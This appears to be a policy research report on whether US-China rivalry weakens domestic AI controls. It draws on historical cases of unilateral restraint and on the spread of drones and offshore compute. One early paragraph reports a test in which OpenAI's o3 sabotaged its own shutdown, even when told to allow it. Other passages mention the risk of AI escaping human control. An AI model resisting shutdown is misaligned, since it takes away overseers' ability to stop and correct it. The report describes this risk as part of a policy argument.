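Rivalry can favour some domestic controls. Dodge and Hochberg, for example, want strict limits on the chips, software and cloud services that American companies sell to China. They cite estimates that the West's control over such inputs could last five to ten years. (They note that Claude largely wrote the part of the article containing these estimates, which they then edited.) Abiri's claim that a lead lasts only months is compatible with these estimates because it concerns the quality of models, not the supply of equipment.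 The US government's temporary export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 may be another example of rivalry favouring controls, if analysts are right that they were meant to keep the models from China.

In their article, they also argue for caution, reporting a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers had explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that controlling the spread of such technology is incredibly important, but still recommend that the United States develop it as quickly as possible.

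### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues reject that recommendation. They warn that a race to superintelligence could end with the United States losing, a war, or AI escaping human control. They think China does not yet appear to be racing, at least judging by its public statements and behaviour. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States had constructed and promoted almost the whole story of such a race. China might still start racing if it came to believe the United States was determined to win.

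A country can compete hard over drones, cyber weapons and command software without trying to build superintelligence, and the Chinese army's thousands of AI-related requests suggest that China is doing so. If China is not trying to build superintelligence, American restraint on it would be less risky, but restraint on military AI might still be unsafe.

Rendall and colleagues favour cooperation on safety, but they also want the United States to act alone if necessary. No country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligent system, so any country that learns how to make such systems safe has a reason to share the method. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research could also signal that a country does not want a race.

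These measures avoid much of Dodge and Hochberg's objection because they involve research and openness and do not require the United States to stop building anything. They still take up the time of researchers who could be working on more capable systems. In the race models, there is also a risk that rivals will deploy a technology sooner because it has become somewhat safer.

### Controls that advanced despite rivalry

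China has relaxed some AI rules, apparently to help its companies compete. The final version of its 2023 measures on generative AI dropped a general licensing requirement and a demand for accuracy that companies could not realistically have met, but kept security assessments and content controls. Abiri reads this as a milder version of the American pattern but warns that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives because it does not debate its rules openly.

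In November 2026 China moved in the other direction with its plan to speed up AI legislation. That month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

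The Qiushi essay is not law, but it suggests that some influential people in Beijing regard loss of control as a danger to China itself. Dodge and Hochberg would probably see it as another attempt to slow the United States through talk of global governance, though Qiushi is written mainly for party members, and a warning meant only for foreigners would more naturally appear elsewhere. A government that fears loss of control has a reason to regulate its own companies whatever its rival does. It is unclear from the essay whether the party would apply the same caution to its army.

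Controls have advanced in the United States too. California and New York adopted laws on frontier models after the House voted to ban such laws. The argument about China may be less persuasive to state legislators, who are not responsible for national defence, than to members of Congress. Britain has threatened AI developers with legislation if they do not give it full visibility of new models. It also gives its AI Security Institute about eight times the budget of its American counterpart.

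Rivalry is only one influence on whether governments adopt or keep domestic controls, and it does not always weaken those controls. It seems to matter most where the same government sets AI rules and competes militarily, and where companies that oppose the rules can appeal to national security.

### How the feedback distorts comparisons

If governments under strong competitive pressure adopt fewer controls, a control can appear to reduce rivalry even when it has no effect. Suppose that 10 states face a strong rival and 10 do not. Military AI spending grows by 30 percent in each state in the first group and by 10 percent in each state in the second, whether or not the state adopts a control. Two states in the first group adopt one, compared with eight in the second. Spending growth then averages 14 percent among states with the control and 26 percent among states without it.

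| | States with a control | States without a control |
|---|---|---|
| Strong rival | 2 states, 30% growth | 8 states, 30% growth |
| No strong rival | 8 states, 10% growth | 2 states, 10% growth |
| Average growth | 14% | 26% |

It would be a mistake to conclude from the averages alone that controls cut growth by 12 percentage points. Comparing states that face similar rivals removes the error but requires a good measure of how threatened each government feels.

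Observers can mistake a government's decision to drop a control for the cause of later military spending. The Trump administration repealed Biden's executive order on AI and then sought billions of dollars for autonomous military systems. The repeal need not have caused the request, because an administration determined to beat China had reason to do both.

The distortion can also make a control look harmful. If a sudden advance in AI prompts China to pass its planned law in 2027 and then to order more AI systems for its military, the law may seem to have intensified the rivalry.

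Claims that controls have no effect are also hard to test, because governments that fear a rival adopt few strict ones. Researchers need controls that apply to some organisations and not to others for reasons unrelated to rivalry. California's law may offer one. It requires a company to publish a risk plan only if its revenue is above a threshold, and a company just below the threshold faces the same Chinese competitors as one just above it. If companies just above the threshold consistently delivered military products later than those just below it, the law would be a likely cause. But very few companies train models large enough for the law to cover, so researchers might wait years for enough cases. Even then, they would learn how the law affected American suppliers but not how China responded.

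## Whether rivals followed when one state restrained itself

Nobody has yet seen how China would respond to a strict American limit on military AI. But states have restrained themselves before in areas where their rivals were still free to act, such as biological weapons, nuclear tests, anti-satellite missiles and human control over nuclear decisions. Each case raises the same questions: what the state gave up, whether its rivals could check and believed it, and what they did in response and how soon.

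In some of these cases the rival answered restraint with restraint, which political scientists call reciprocity, and in others it did not. In one case, the rival signed a treaty and secretly expanded its weapons programme.

### The American renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, limited American research on them to defence, and told the Defense Department to plan the disposal of its stocks. In February 1970 he extended the renunciation to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce, and he made neither decision conditional on a Soviet promise.

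The United States gave up a working biological arsenal that it did not value highly. Trials in the 1960s had suggested that the weapons could affect large areas, but their effects depended on the weather, and a disease might spread to friendly troops. Nuclear weapons already deterred a major attack. Officials also worried that poorer states would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

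The Soviet Union responded fairly quickly in negotiations. Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, while the Soviet Union had insisted on covering chemical weapons too. It dropped that condition in March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, less than two and a half years after Nixon's announcement. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections.

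The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then violated it. Around 1973 its government created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that worked on weapons alongside older military laboratories. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, but President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

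#### What Soviet officials believed

Many people in the Soviet programme apparently thought that the United States was cheating too. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon. In December 1991 he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation, and the disused buildings convinced him that the American programme had ended.

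American intelligence may have encouraged the suspicion. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat and intelligence analyst, wrote in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. If Garthoff was right, the FBI was undermining a signal that another part of the US government had sent. In 1975 a Senate inquiry revealed that the CIA had disobeyed Nixon's order by keeping about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, though this was far too little to fight a war with.

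This evidence is stronger for the staff of the Soviet programme than for the leaders who approved it. Alibek joined Biopreparat after the expansion had begun, and the Senate revealed the CIA's toxin too late to have influenced the decision to expand. No known Soviet document shows that the false reports caused that decision. The leaders had other reasons to expand. Prominent scientists had warned them that the country was falling behind in molecular biology, and the leaders may also have seen a chance to get ahead while the United States held back.

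Inspections might have reassured the Soviet government if it was mainly motivated by a belief that the Americans were cheating, but if it mainly wanted an advantage, they could at most have exposed its work. The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, so the American decision did not create it, but the decision did not stop it from growing either.

### Pauses in nuclear testing

Foreign governments can detect most nuclear tests from fallout or seismic waves, so a promise to stop testing is easier to check than a promise about laboratory work. Even so, when one state has paused testing, its rivals have only sometimes followed.

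The Soviet Union announced a pause in nuclear testing in March 1958. It had just finished a series of tests, and a large American series was about to start. The United States and Britain carried on, and the Soviet Union resumed that autumn. All three stopped in November, soon after talks on a treaty had begun. The pause lasted almost three years without a treaty, although France, which had not joined, exploded its first bomb in 1960.

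A pause does more harm to the side that lets its preparations lapse. The Soviet Union ended the pause in nuclear testing on 1 September 1961 and conducted more than 50 tests by the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. President Eisenhower had declared in December 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume, so the Soviet Union did not simply break a promise. But its laboratories had prepared in secret. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but did not start a major atmospheric series until April 1962.

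One-sided restraint worked much faster in 1963. On 10 June President Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Eight weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect most violations from outside the other's territory, and both could keep developing weapons by testing underground. Kennedy's announcement was not the only cause of the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had given both sides a reason to improve relations, and the treaty talks were already years old.

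#### The Soviet pause that Washington did not join

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, stopped nuclear testing on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused. It called the offer propaganda and said it followed a busy period of Soviet tests. The administration also wanted to keep testing to develop new warheads and check old ones, and it doubted that it could detect every small Soviet explosion.

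Gorbachev extended the pause several times and in 1986 let American scientists install seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. A government that planned to cheat would probably not have invited them. The United States nevertheless carried out more than 20 tests before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, because the administration wanted to keep testing even if Soviet compliance could be verified.

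The pause did affect American politics. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest tests for a year, but it dropped the measure before Reagan met Gorbachev that October. Counting only American tests would miss this influence on Congress.

#### The pauses of the early 1990s

Gorbachev announced another pause in nuclear testing on 5 October 1991, as part of a reply to President George H. W. Bush, who had announced large one-sided cuts in short-range nuclear weapons eight days earlier. France suspended its tests in April 1992. That October, a US law imposed a nine-month pause on American testing, which President Clinton later extended.

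The law was a domestic control of the kind at issue for AI, because Congress used it to restrict the American nuclear programme despite the Bush administration's reluctance. It prohibited American tests after September 1996 unless another state tested after that date.

China kept testing nuclear weapons until July 1996, almost five years after Gorbachev announced a Soviet testing moratorium. It had carried out only about 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, so it had more to learn from each one. France resumed testing in 1995, completed six tests and then stopped for good. Both countries accepted a lasting limit only after they had finished the tests they considered most important.

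The main nuclear powers signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, but India and Pakistan still tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it has not entered into force. In 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification, saying that it was matching the position of the United States, which had signed but not ratified.

### The pledge against destructive anti-satellite tests

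In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, leaving at least 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track from the ground. In April 2022 the United States became the first country to pledge not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight from the Earth to their target. By January 2025, 37 other countries had made the same pledge, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* (2025).

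That number overstates the effect on military programmes, because most of the countries that joined could not have destroyed a satellite this way. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have ever done it, and Russia, China and India did not join.

China and Russia also opposed the American effort to spread the pledge. They voted against the UN General Assembly's *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), which called on all states to make the commitment and passed by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions, including India's. Foye and Rosa Hernández (2022) report in *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban* that opponents argued the resolution would do little to prevent an arms race in space because the United States already had a working anti-satellite capability. The opponents could see the pledge as an attempt to freeze an American advantage even if they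 believed the United States would keep it.

#### What the United States gave up

The United States had last destroyed a satellite in 2008, and its pledge does not prevent it from developing such missiles or using them in a war. The Secure World Foundation adds that the Department of Defense strongly supported the pledge because debris threatens the satellites that American forces rely on. Debris from a Chinese test in 2007 was still a danger 18 years later.

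The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* explains why a state can manage without destructive tests. A satellite follows a predictable path, while an incoming missile may arrive at any time and release decoys, so a military can gain confidence in its anti-satellite weapons from simulations and missile-defence tests. If the United States had doubted that it could disrupt enemy satellites without further destructive tests, it would almost certainly not have pledged not to conduct them.

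By the same reasoning, China and Russia should not need destructive tests either. They may have refused to follow the United States because anti-satellite missiles use much of the same technology as missile defences, which all three powers want to improve. They also wanted any agreement to cover weapons in space. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the US announcement criticised earlier Chinese and Russian tests without mentioning American ones. This probably made agreement harder.

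#### Whether the pledge changed behaviour

China and Russia refused to join the pledge, but that does not prove they ignored it, since a state can hold back without making a promise. The Federation of American Scientists mentions no destructive missile test after Russia's in 2021. But states other than the United States had carried out only three such tests in the 15 years from 2007 to 2021, or about one every five years. If they had continued at that rate, with each test independent of the others, the chance of a four-year gap would be e^(−0.8), or about 45 percent. Four years without a test are therefore weak evidence that the pledge worked.

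The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* reports that Russia placed probable prototypes of orbital anti-satellite weapons in space in 2022, 2024 and 2025. The American pledge did not cover such weapons, and Russia had launched similar prototypes in 2017 and 2019, so there is no sign that the pledge caused the later launches.

In January 2025 President Trump weakened the US message of restraint by ordering a national missile defence, now called Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in orbit. Raju (2026) writes in *Space security governance* that these would be the first weapons a state had openly deployed in orbit. China and Russia jointly condemned the plan in May 2025. The United States could keep its promise about missile tests and still convince both rivals that it was becoming more dangerous in space.

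In an older case of restraint, Nixon declined to start a new anti-satellite weapons programme in response to Soviet tests, and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1971 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). Both governments mainly wanted to protect arms control talks that were already under way. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1976, after those talks had produced their first agreements.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

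The case closest to military AI is a set of promises that AI will not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Britain promised in June 2022 to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control and urged other nuclear powers to do the same. In August it committed with the United States and France to keep humans involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. China affirmed a similar principle in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans need to control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

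The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, also lists statements by Russia, India and Pakistan. In its report to the 2026 conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia said that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in its nuclear forces. The Trump administration reaffirmed the American position in May 2026. This principle therefore has support from all the main nuclear rivals, unlike the anti-satellite pledge.

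However, their promises differ in scope. The three Western powers promised human control over informing decisions about nuclear use as well as executing them, which could cover an AI system that analyses radar signals and warns a president of an attack. The joint statement by Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision itself. A government could satisfy it by having a human approve a launch, even if AI had selected the evidence and ranked the options and the human had only five minutes to choose.

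States probably gave up little by making these promises. Leaders have strong reasons to keep control of weapons that could destroy their own countries, even without a promise from a rival. Former Soviet engineers have said that their government considered a fully automatic system in the 1980s for retaliating after its leaders had died, but chose one that left the final step to officers in a bunker. The recent statements don't mention any system that a state cancelled or changed.

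Outsiders also cannot check whether these governments follow the principle. The Arms Control Association reports that the nuclear powers have no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations and are not holding talks on how to enforce the principle. They have also resisted stronger commitments. All nuclear-armed states voted against a 2025 UN resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear weapons or abstained, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), an analysis from RSIS, a Singaporean research institute.

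It is hard to say whether China was following the Western example. Its statement came 27 months after those of the three Western powers and grew out of talks with Washington, so negotiation explains it at least as well as imitation does. Even a vague promise may be useful, because a government that later automated a launch decision would have to explain the change to its allies and perhaps to its own officers.

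### Why broader pledges on military AI have spread less

In February 2023 the United States introduced a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration, which is not legally binding, asks states to take steps such as testing their systems and keeping military AI within a responsible human chain of command. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reports that 47 states had endorsed it by November 2023. They included Britain, France, Germany and Japan. The Asia Business Daily's *46 Countries Including South Korea and the US Urge Responsible Use* reports that China, Russia and North Korea were not among them.

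The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Support for the summits' final documents grew and then shrank.

| Summit | States that endorsed the final document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 on the day, 45 on a later list | No | No |

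RSIS reports that China gave its endorsement in 2023. Waldersee (2026), however, writes in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that both earlier documents went ahead without China, and apparently treats the two as one. The 2026 list comes from the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). It includes three nuclear-armed states, Britain, France and Pakistan, but not Russia, India or Israel.

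The 2026 document set out 20 principles for states to accept, including human responsibility for AI weapons, thorough testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable with the more concrete policies. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, called the choice between responsible limits and keeping up with adversaries a "prisoner's dilemma".

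The American absence has explanations other than rivalry with China. Delegates also blamed strained relations between the United States and Europe, and RSIS mentions concern that the United States might annex Greenland. The United States had endorsed the two earlier documents under Biden, when it was already competing with China. Its own 2023 declaration remains in place but seems to receive little attention, according to the Irregular Warfare Center.

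China's record is also hard to interpret. In 2024 it declined to endorse the document, which called for human control over nuclear weapons, but two months later Xi affirmed that principle with Biden. China may have objected to the document's wider wording, to other parts of it, or to a process led by American allies.

#### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks aimed at something stronger than a declaration. States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. In December 2021 they failed to agree to negotiate a new treaty, and Reuters' *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'* reported that Russia, India and the United States were among the countries with doubts.

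Support for negotiations has grown since then. According to the peace organisation WILPF, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of an existing draft rose from just over 40 to more than 70 during one week of talks in March 2026. In September an expert group finished three years of work and produced its final report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the report as significantly watered down.

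At a conference that November to decide the next step, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so delegates settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. States now have until 2028 to work on a possible accord, with no commitment that it will be binding, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

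The convention decides by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. The result shows what the most reluctant government would accept, which may be much less than most governments want. States could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the military powers, but it would bind few of the countries that lead in these weapons.

China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It defines them so narrowly that few armed forces would want them, for example as weapons that nobody can stop once they have started. The ban would also leave China free to develop less extreme autonomous weapons.

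### When rivals are more likely to follow

The table applies the same questions to the main cases.

| Restraint | What the state gave up | Could rivals check? | Did they believe it? | What rivals did, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons, 1969 | A working arsenal of limited value | Hardly | Soviet weapons scientists did not; their leaders' views are unclear | Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972 and expanded a secret programme from about 1973 |
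| Soviet nuclear tests, 1958 | Tests, just after a series had ended | Mostly | Washington was sceptical | United States and Britain stopped seven months later, once talks had begun |
| Soviet nuclear tests, 1985 | Tests for 18 months | Mostly, with foreign instruments from 1986 | Washington doubted the motive | United States kept testing |
| Soviet nuclear tests, 1991 | Tests, as the Cold War ended | Mostly | Largely | United States stopped after a year, China after almost five |
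| US anti-satellite tests, 2022 | One type of test, not the weapon | Yes | Probably, but China and Russia saw little sacrifice | 37 states joined by January 2025, without China or Russia |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2022 | No known system | No | Unclear | China affirmed a narrower principle after 27 months |

#### Costly signals

A promise is more convincing if a state that did not mean it would be unlikely to take the same step. Suppose that China thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the United States sincerely wants to limit autonomous weapons. A sincere government would make a public statement 90 percent of the time, and an insincere one 80 percent of the time. After a statement, China's estimate should rise only slightly:

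(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 33 percent

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the United States is sincere about restraint. The United States then closes a production line, which a sincere government would do 80 percent of the time and an insincere one 20 percent of the time. The rival should raise its estimate to 63 percent. The Soviet decision to admit American seismologists was a signal of this kind. Most AI declarations are closer to public statements, which an insincere government could easily make too.

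A state may not reciprocate even when it is convinced that its rival has shown restraint. In 1986, Washington had good evidence that the Soviet Union had stopped nuclear testing, but it kept testing because it wanted new warheads. As in the race models, a state that knows it can win may see its rival's restraint as an opportunity.

#### Verification

Verification seems to help, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient for rivals to follow. Most states could detect anti-satellite tests, yet China and Russia refused to join the pledge. The nuclear powers endorsed human control although nobody could verify compliance. The lack of inspections was much more serious where a state could gain a lot by cheating, as with biological weapons.

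Limits on military AI, like those on biological weapons, would be hard to verify. Inspectors might count drones, but an army could install new targeting software after they left. Romansky recommends confidence-building measures, including data exchanges, crisis hotlines and regular talks. These could correct some mistaken fears, but they would not prove that a state had kept a promise.

Promises about visible behaviour would be easier to check than the internal reviews that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires. For example, a state could pledge to keep armed uncrewed aircraft a certain distance from foreign warships, whose crews could use radar to check whether it kept its pledge.

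#### Low military value

States found it easiest to stop an activity they no longer needed. In 1963 they could give up atmospheric nuclear tests because they could test underground, and by 2022 the United States could rely on simulations and missile-defence tests instead of destructive anti-satellite tests. But whether a rival followed depended more on the activity's value to the rival than on its value to the state that stopped first. American officials saw limited use for biological weapons, while Soviet officials considered them worth a huge secret programme. China continued nuclear tests in the 1990s because it had done so few.

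Restraint reveals little about a state's intentions unless the state gives up something valuable, but doing so also offers the rival a larger advantage. The most promising limits may be those that require a noticeable sacrifice and remove a danger both sides fear. Limits on atmospheric nuclear testing came close, since fallout harmed the testing country too.

Military AI as a whole does not meet this description, because great powers expect large gains from it. Narrower limits have better prospects. Human control over nuclear launch attracted wide support partly because it left almost every other military use of AI unrestricted.

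The timing of restraint also affects how rivals see it. The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in 1958 after completing a test series, and the United States renounced anti-satellite missile tests after showing that its missile worked. In both cases, the rival could reasonably suspect an attempt to preserve a lead. An American limit on autonomous weapons would raise the same suspicion if it came just after the United States had fielded thousands of them.

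### How little a few cases can prove

Six cases are too few to separate the effects of costly signals, verification and military value, since these conditions can combine in eight ways even if each is simply present or absent. The cases are also not independent, because Gorbachev's second pause built on the first. Better political relations could explain both the restraint and the rival's response, especially in 1963 and 1991.

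The selection of cases is also biased, because historians remember restraint that led to a treaty or a scandal and may overlook programmes that governments cancelled without any foreign reaction. Different cases would give a different impression. The Soviet Union made no comparable cut when President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, but it responded substantially to President Bush's 1991 nuclear cuts within eight days.

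A condition that fits is also easy to find once the outcome is known. Someone who judges a weapon's military value by whether states gave it up will always find that they gave up weapons of low value. A fairer test would rate military value and ease of verification beforehand. Researchers could do this now for limits on autonomous weapons that states might propose before 2028, then see which limits the United States, China and Russia accept.

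## Whether the risks moved to other states

A control can move risks to other countries even when no rival government responds to it. There is good evidence that this has happened with the trade in armed drones and with the computing that AI developers use.

In both cases, however, the limit was an export control, which is not domestic governance. The cases therefore show that the channels exist, but not how much activity a civil AI law or an army's own rules would push abroad.

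### How a limit could raise risk elsewhere

Regulatory arbitrage occurs when companies exploit differences between countries' rules, for example by moving work to the country with the loosest ones. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) argue in *AI regulation* that competition over AI forces governments and companies to weigh this risk against fragmentation, in which every country has its own rules. Countries with similar interests could form clubs with common rules, but the researchers expect conflicting interests to hinder this and push states towards isolation. Their examples come from competition policy, privacy, intellectual property and cloud computing. In military AI, a club of allies could stop a company from exploiting differences between its members' rules, but the company could still move to a state outside the club.

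Activity abroad often grows for reasons unrelated to a control. The table separates displacement from such growth for five channels.

| Channel | What would count as displacement | What would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Companies or researchers relocate | A company moves a restricted project that it would otherwise have kept at home | It opens a foreign office to be near customers or investors |
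| Testing in a state with fewer rules, or at war | A regulator refuses or delays a trial, and the developer runs it abroad | The developer wants combat conditions that no test range offers |
| Sales by an unrestricted exporter | A supplier refuses a buyer, who then buys a similar weapon elsewhere | The buyer preferred the other seller's price or delivery time |
| Computing rented abroad | A developer moves its training runs after losing access to chips at home | It rents computers to serve its foreign users |
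| Copied or openly released models | Users switch to a foreign model because a rule removed or weakened the domestic one | The foreign model is cheaper or better |

A company's decision to leave often has both kinds of cause, such as a testing rule and a tax bill. The rule counts as a cause only if the company would have stayed without it. Moving an activity can also reduce its risk. For example, a trial moved from a crowded country to an empty desert may endanger fewer people.

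### Armed drones

The best-measured precedent is the spread of armed drones. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement from 1987, agree that in most circumstances they will not export anything that can carry more than 500 kilograms for more than 300 kilometres. Its founders wanted to stop the spread of missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, but the limit also covered large drones. The United States applied the limit strictly for decades.

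*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) reports that 18 countries obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019. Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had them. Eleven of the 18 bought from China, while the United States exported armed drones only to France.

China is not a member of the regime, although it says that it follows the guidelines and that its export models fall just below the limit. It also asks less of its customers than the United States does. A 2015 U.S. policy required buyers of American drones to promise to obey international law and not to use the aircraft for unlawful surveillance or unlawful force against their own people. The United States could cut off spare parts and ammunition if they broke the promise. Nine of China's eleven customers were not democracies when they first acquired the drones. Overall, non-democracies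 were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones in those years.

#### Four refusals and four Chinese sales

Jordan, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all bought Chinese armed drones after the United States refused their requests for American ones. War on the Rocks reports that King Abdullah of Jordan had repeatedly requested armed Predators to patrol the country's borders during the campaign against the Islamic State. The United States refused in 2015, and Jordan bought the Chinese CH-4. This closely fits the definition of displacement, because Jordan wanted the American drone first.

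These four cases do not show how often a refusal leads to a purchase elsewhere. They are well known because the buyers found another seller, and a state that gave up after a refusal would not appear in a list of drone owners. Four purchases from China would mean that half of the refused states switched if the United States had turned down eight, but all of them if it had turned down only these four.

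#### What China's entry changed

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann tested the wider pattern in *Who's prone to drone?* (2022), with data on which countries pursued and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Until 2010, a country's type of government made no significant difference. From 2011, non-democracies were significantly more likely both to seek armed drones and to get them. The researchers attribute the change to China's entry into the market, which made drones easier to obtain, especially for non-democracies. Security threats such as terrorism also mattered, and states that wanted higher international status were more likely to pursue the weapons.

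The timing supports the claim that a new seller changed who acquired drones. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) goes further and claims that US adherence to the missile regime gave rise to Chinese and Turkish competition. But China also used the sales to build defence relationships, and it could have undercut American prices even if Washington had sold to everyone. American restraint probably gave China more customers than it would otherwise have had. How many more is unknown, because nobody observed what China would have sold against an unrestricted competitor.

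#### After the United States relaxed its rule

In July 2020 the Trump administration reinterpreted the missile regime to make drones slower than 800 kilometres per hour easier to export. American sales hardly rose afterward, which suggests that the old interpretation had not been the main obstacle. CNAS counted 69 armed drone sales by Turkey, China and the United States to 40 countries between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65 percent of them, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent (five or six sales).

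One explanation is that buyers who switched suppliers because of the control did not return because they had already trained their crews on another country's aircraft. Another is that Washington still refused many requests on other grounds. American drones may also have cost too much. The figures do not show which of these explanations are correct.

Turkey's success as a drone exporter makes the simple story about China less convincing. Chinese sales peaked in 2014, and Turkey had overtaken China by 2021. In *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports* (Tank, Funaiole and colleagues, 2025), Pinar Tank attributes Turkey's success to low prices, fast delivery, a record in combat and lax export conditions. Turkey has belonged to the Missile Technology Control Regime since 1997, but its best-selling drone, the TB2, carries far less than the regime's 500-kilogram payload limit. Its buyers were switching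 to a lighter weapon that the limit did not cover, as well as to a different supplier.

#### Why some buyers do not switch

Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) questions a common argument for arms sales, that another supplier will sell a weapon if the United States does not. A buyer that changes supplier may need new spare parts, training and maintenance, and the new weapon may not work with its existing ones. The buyer may also lose financial aid, or support for the American equipment it already owns. A narrow suspension or a mild condition is therefore less likely to drive a buyer away than a full embargo.

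Switching suppliers was easy for most buyers of armed drones because they had no existing fleet to replace. With military AI, switching is probably easy in some cases and hard in others. An army can download an openly released language model in an afternoon, but targeting software that depends on the army's sensors, data and networks is harder to replace. Even the Pentagon, which had other American suppliers available, took seven months to remove Claude.

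#### From sales to harm

Schwartz, Chin and Bartos (2025), in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse*, argue that the spread of drones has made civil wars longer, deadlier, easier to start and harder to end. But Horowitz and colleagues cite experimental war games in which military decision-makers favoured a less aggressive response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. A sale that moves elsewhere could raise the danger in one kind of conflict and lower it in another, so counting drones does not measure the danger they cause.

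The leakage rate depends on how many additional Chinese sales the refusals cause and how much harm each one does. Suppose the United States refuses ten drone sales, and six of the refused states buy from China. Two of those six would have bought Chinese drones anyway, so the refusals caused four additional Chinese sales. Counted in sales, the leakage rate is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. If a Chinese sale leads to one and a half times as much harm as an American one, because it comes with fewer conditions, the rate is 0.6. If it leads to three times as much harm, the rate is 1.2, and the refusals increase total harm.

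The drones in these studies mostly relied on remote pilots, so the precedent is more about the arms trade than AI. It also involves a limit on exports, and a rule that restricted only how American forces used their own drones would not have led Jordan to buy drones from China.

### Chinese developers and computing abroad

AI developers do not have to own the computers that train their models. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs American export controls, confirmed in guidance that the controls already required a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, including their foreign units. But Chinese companies could generally rent the same chips from a foreign-owned data centre without breaking the rules.

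Many Chinese companies moved AI training abroad. In Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, people with knowledge of the arrangements describe a steady shift to data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia after April 2025. That month the United States restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. DeepSeek, which had stockpiled enough Nvidia chips before the latest bans, kept training in China, which suggests that the controls caused at least part of the move.

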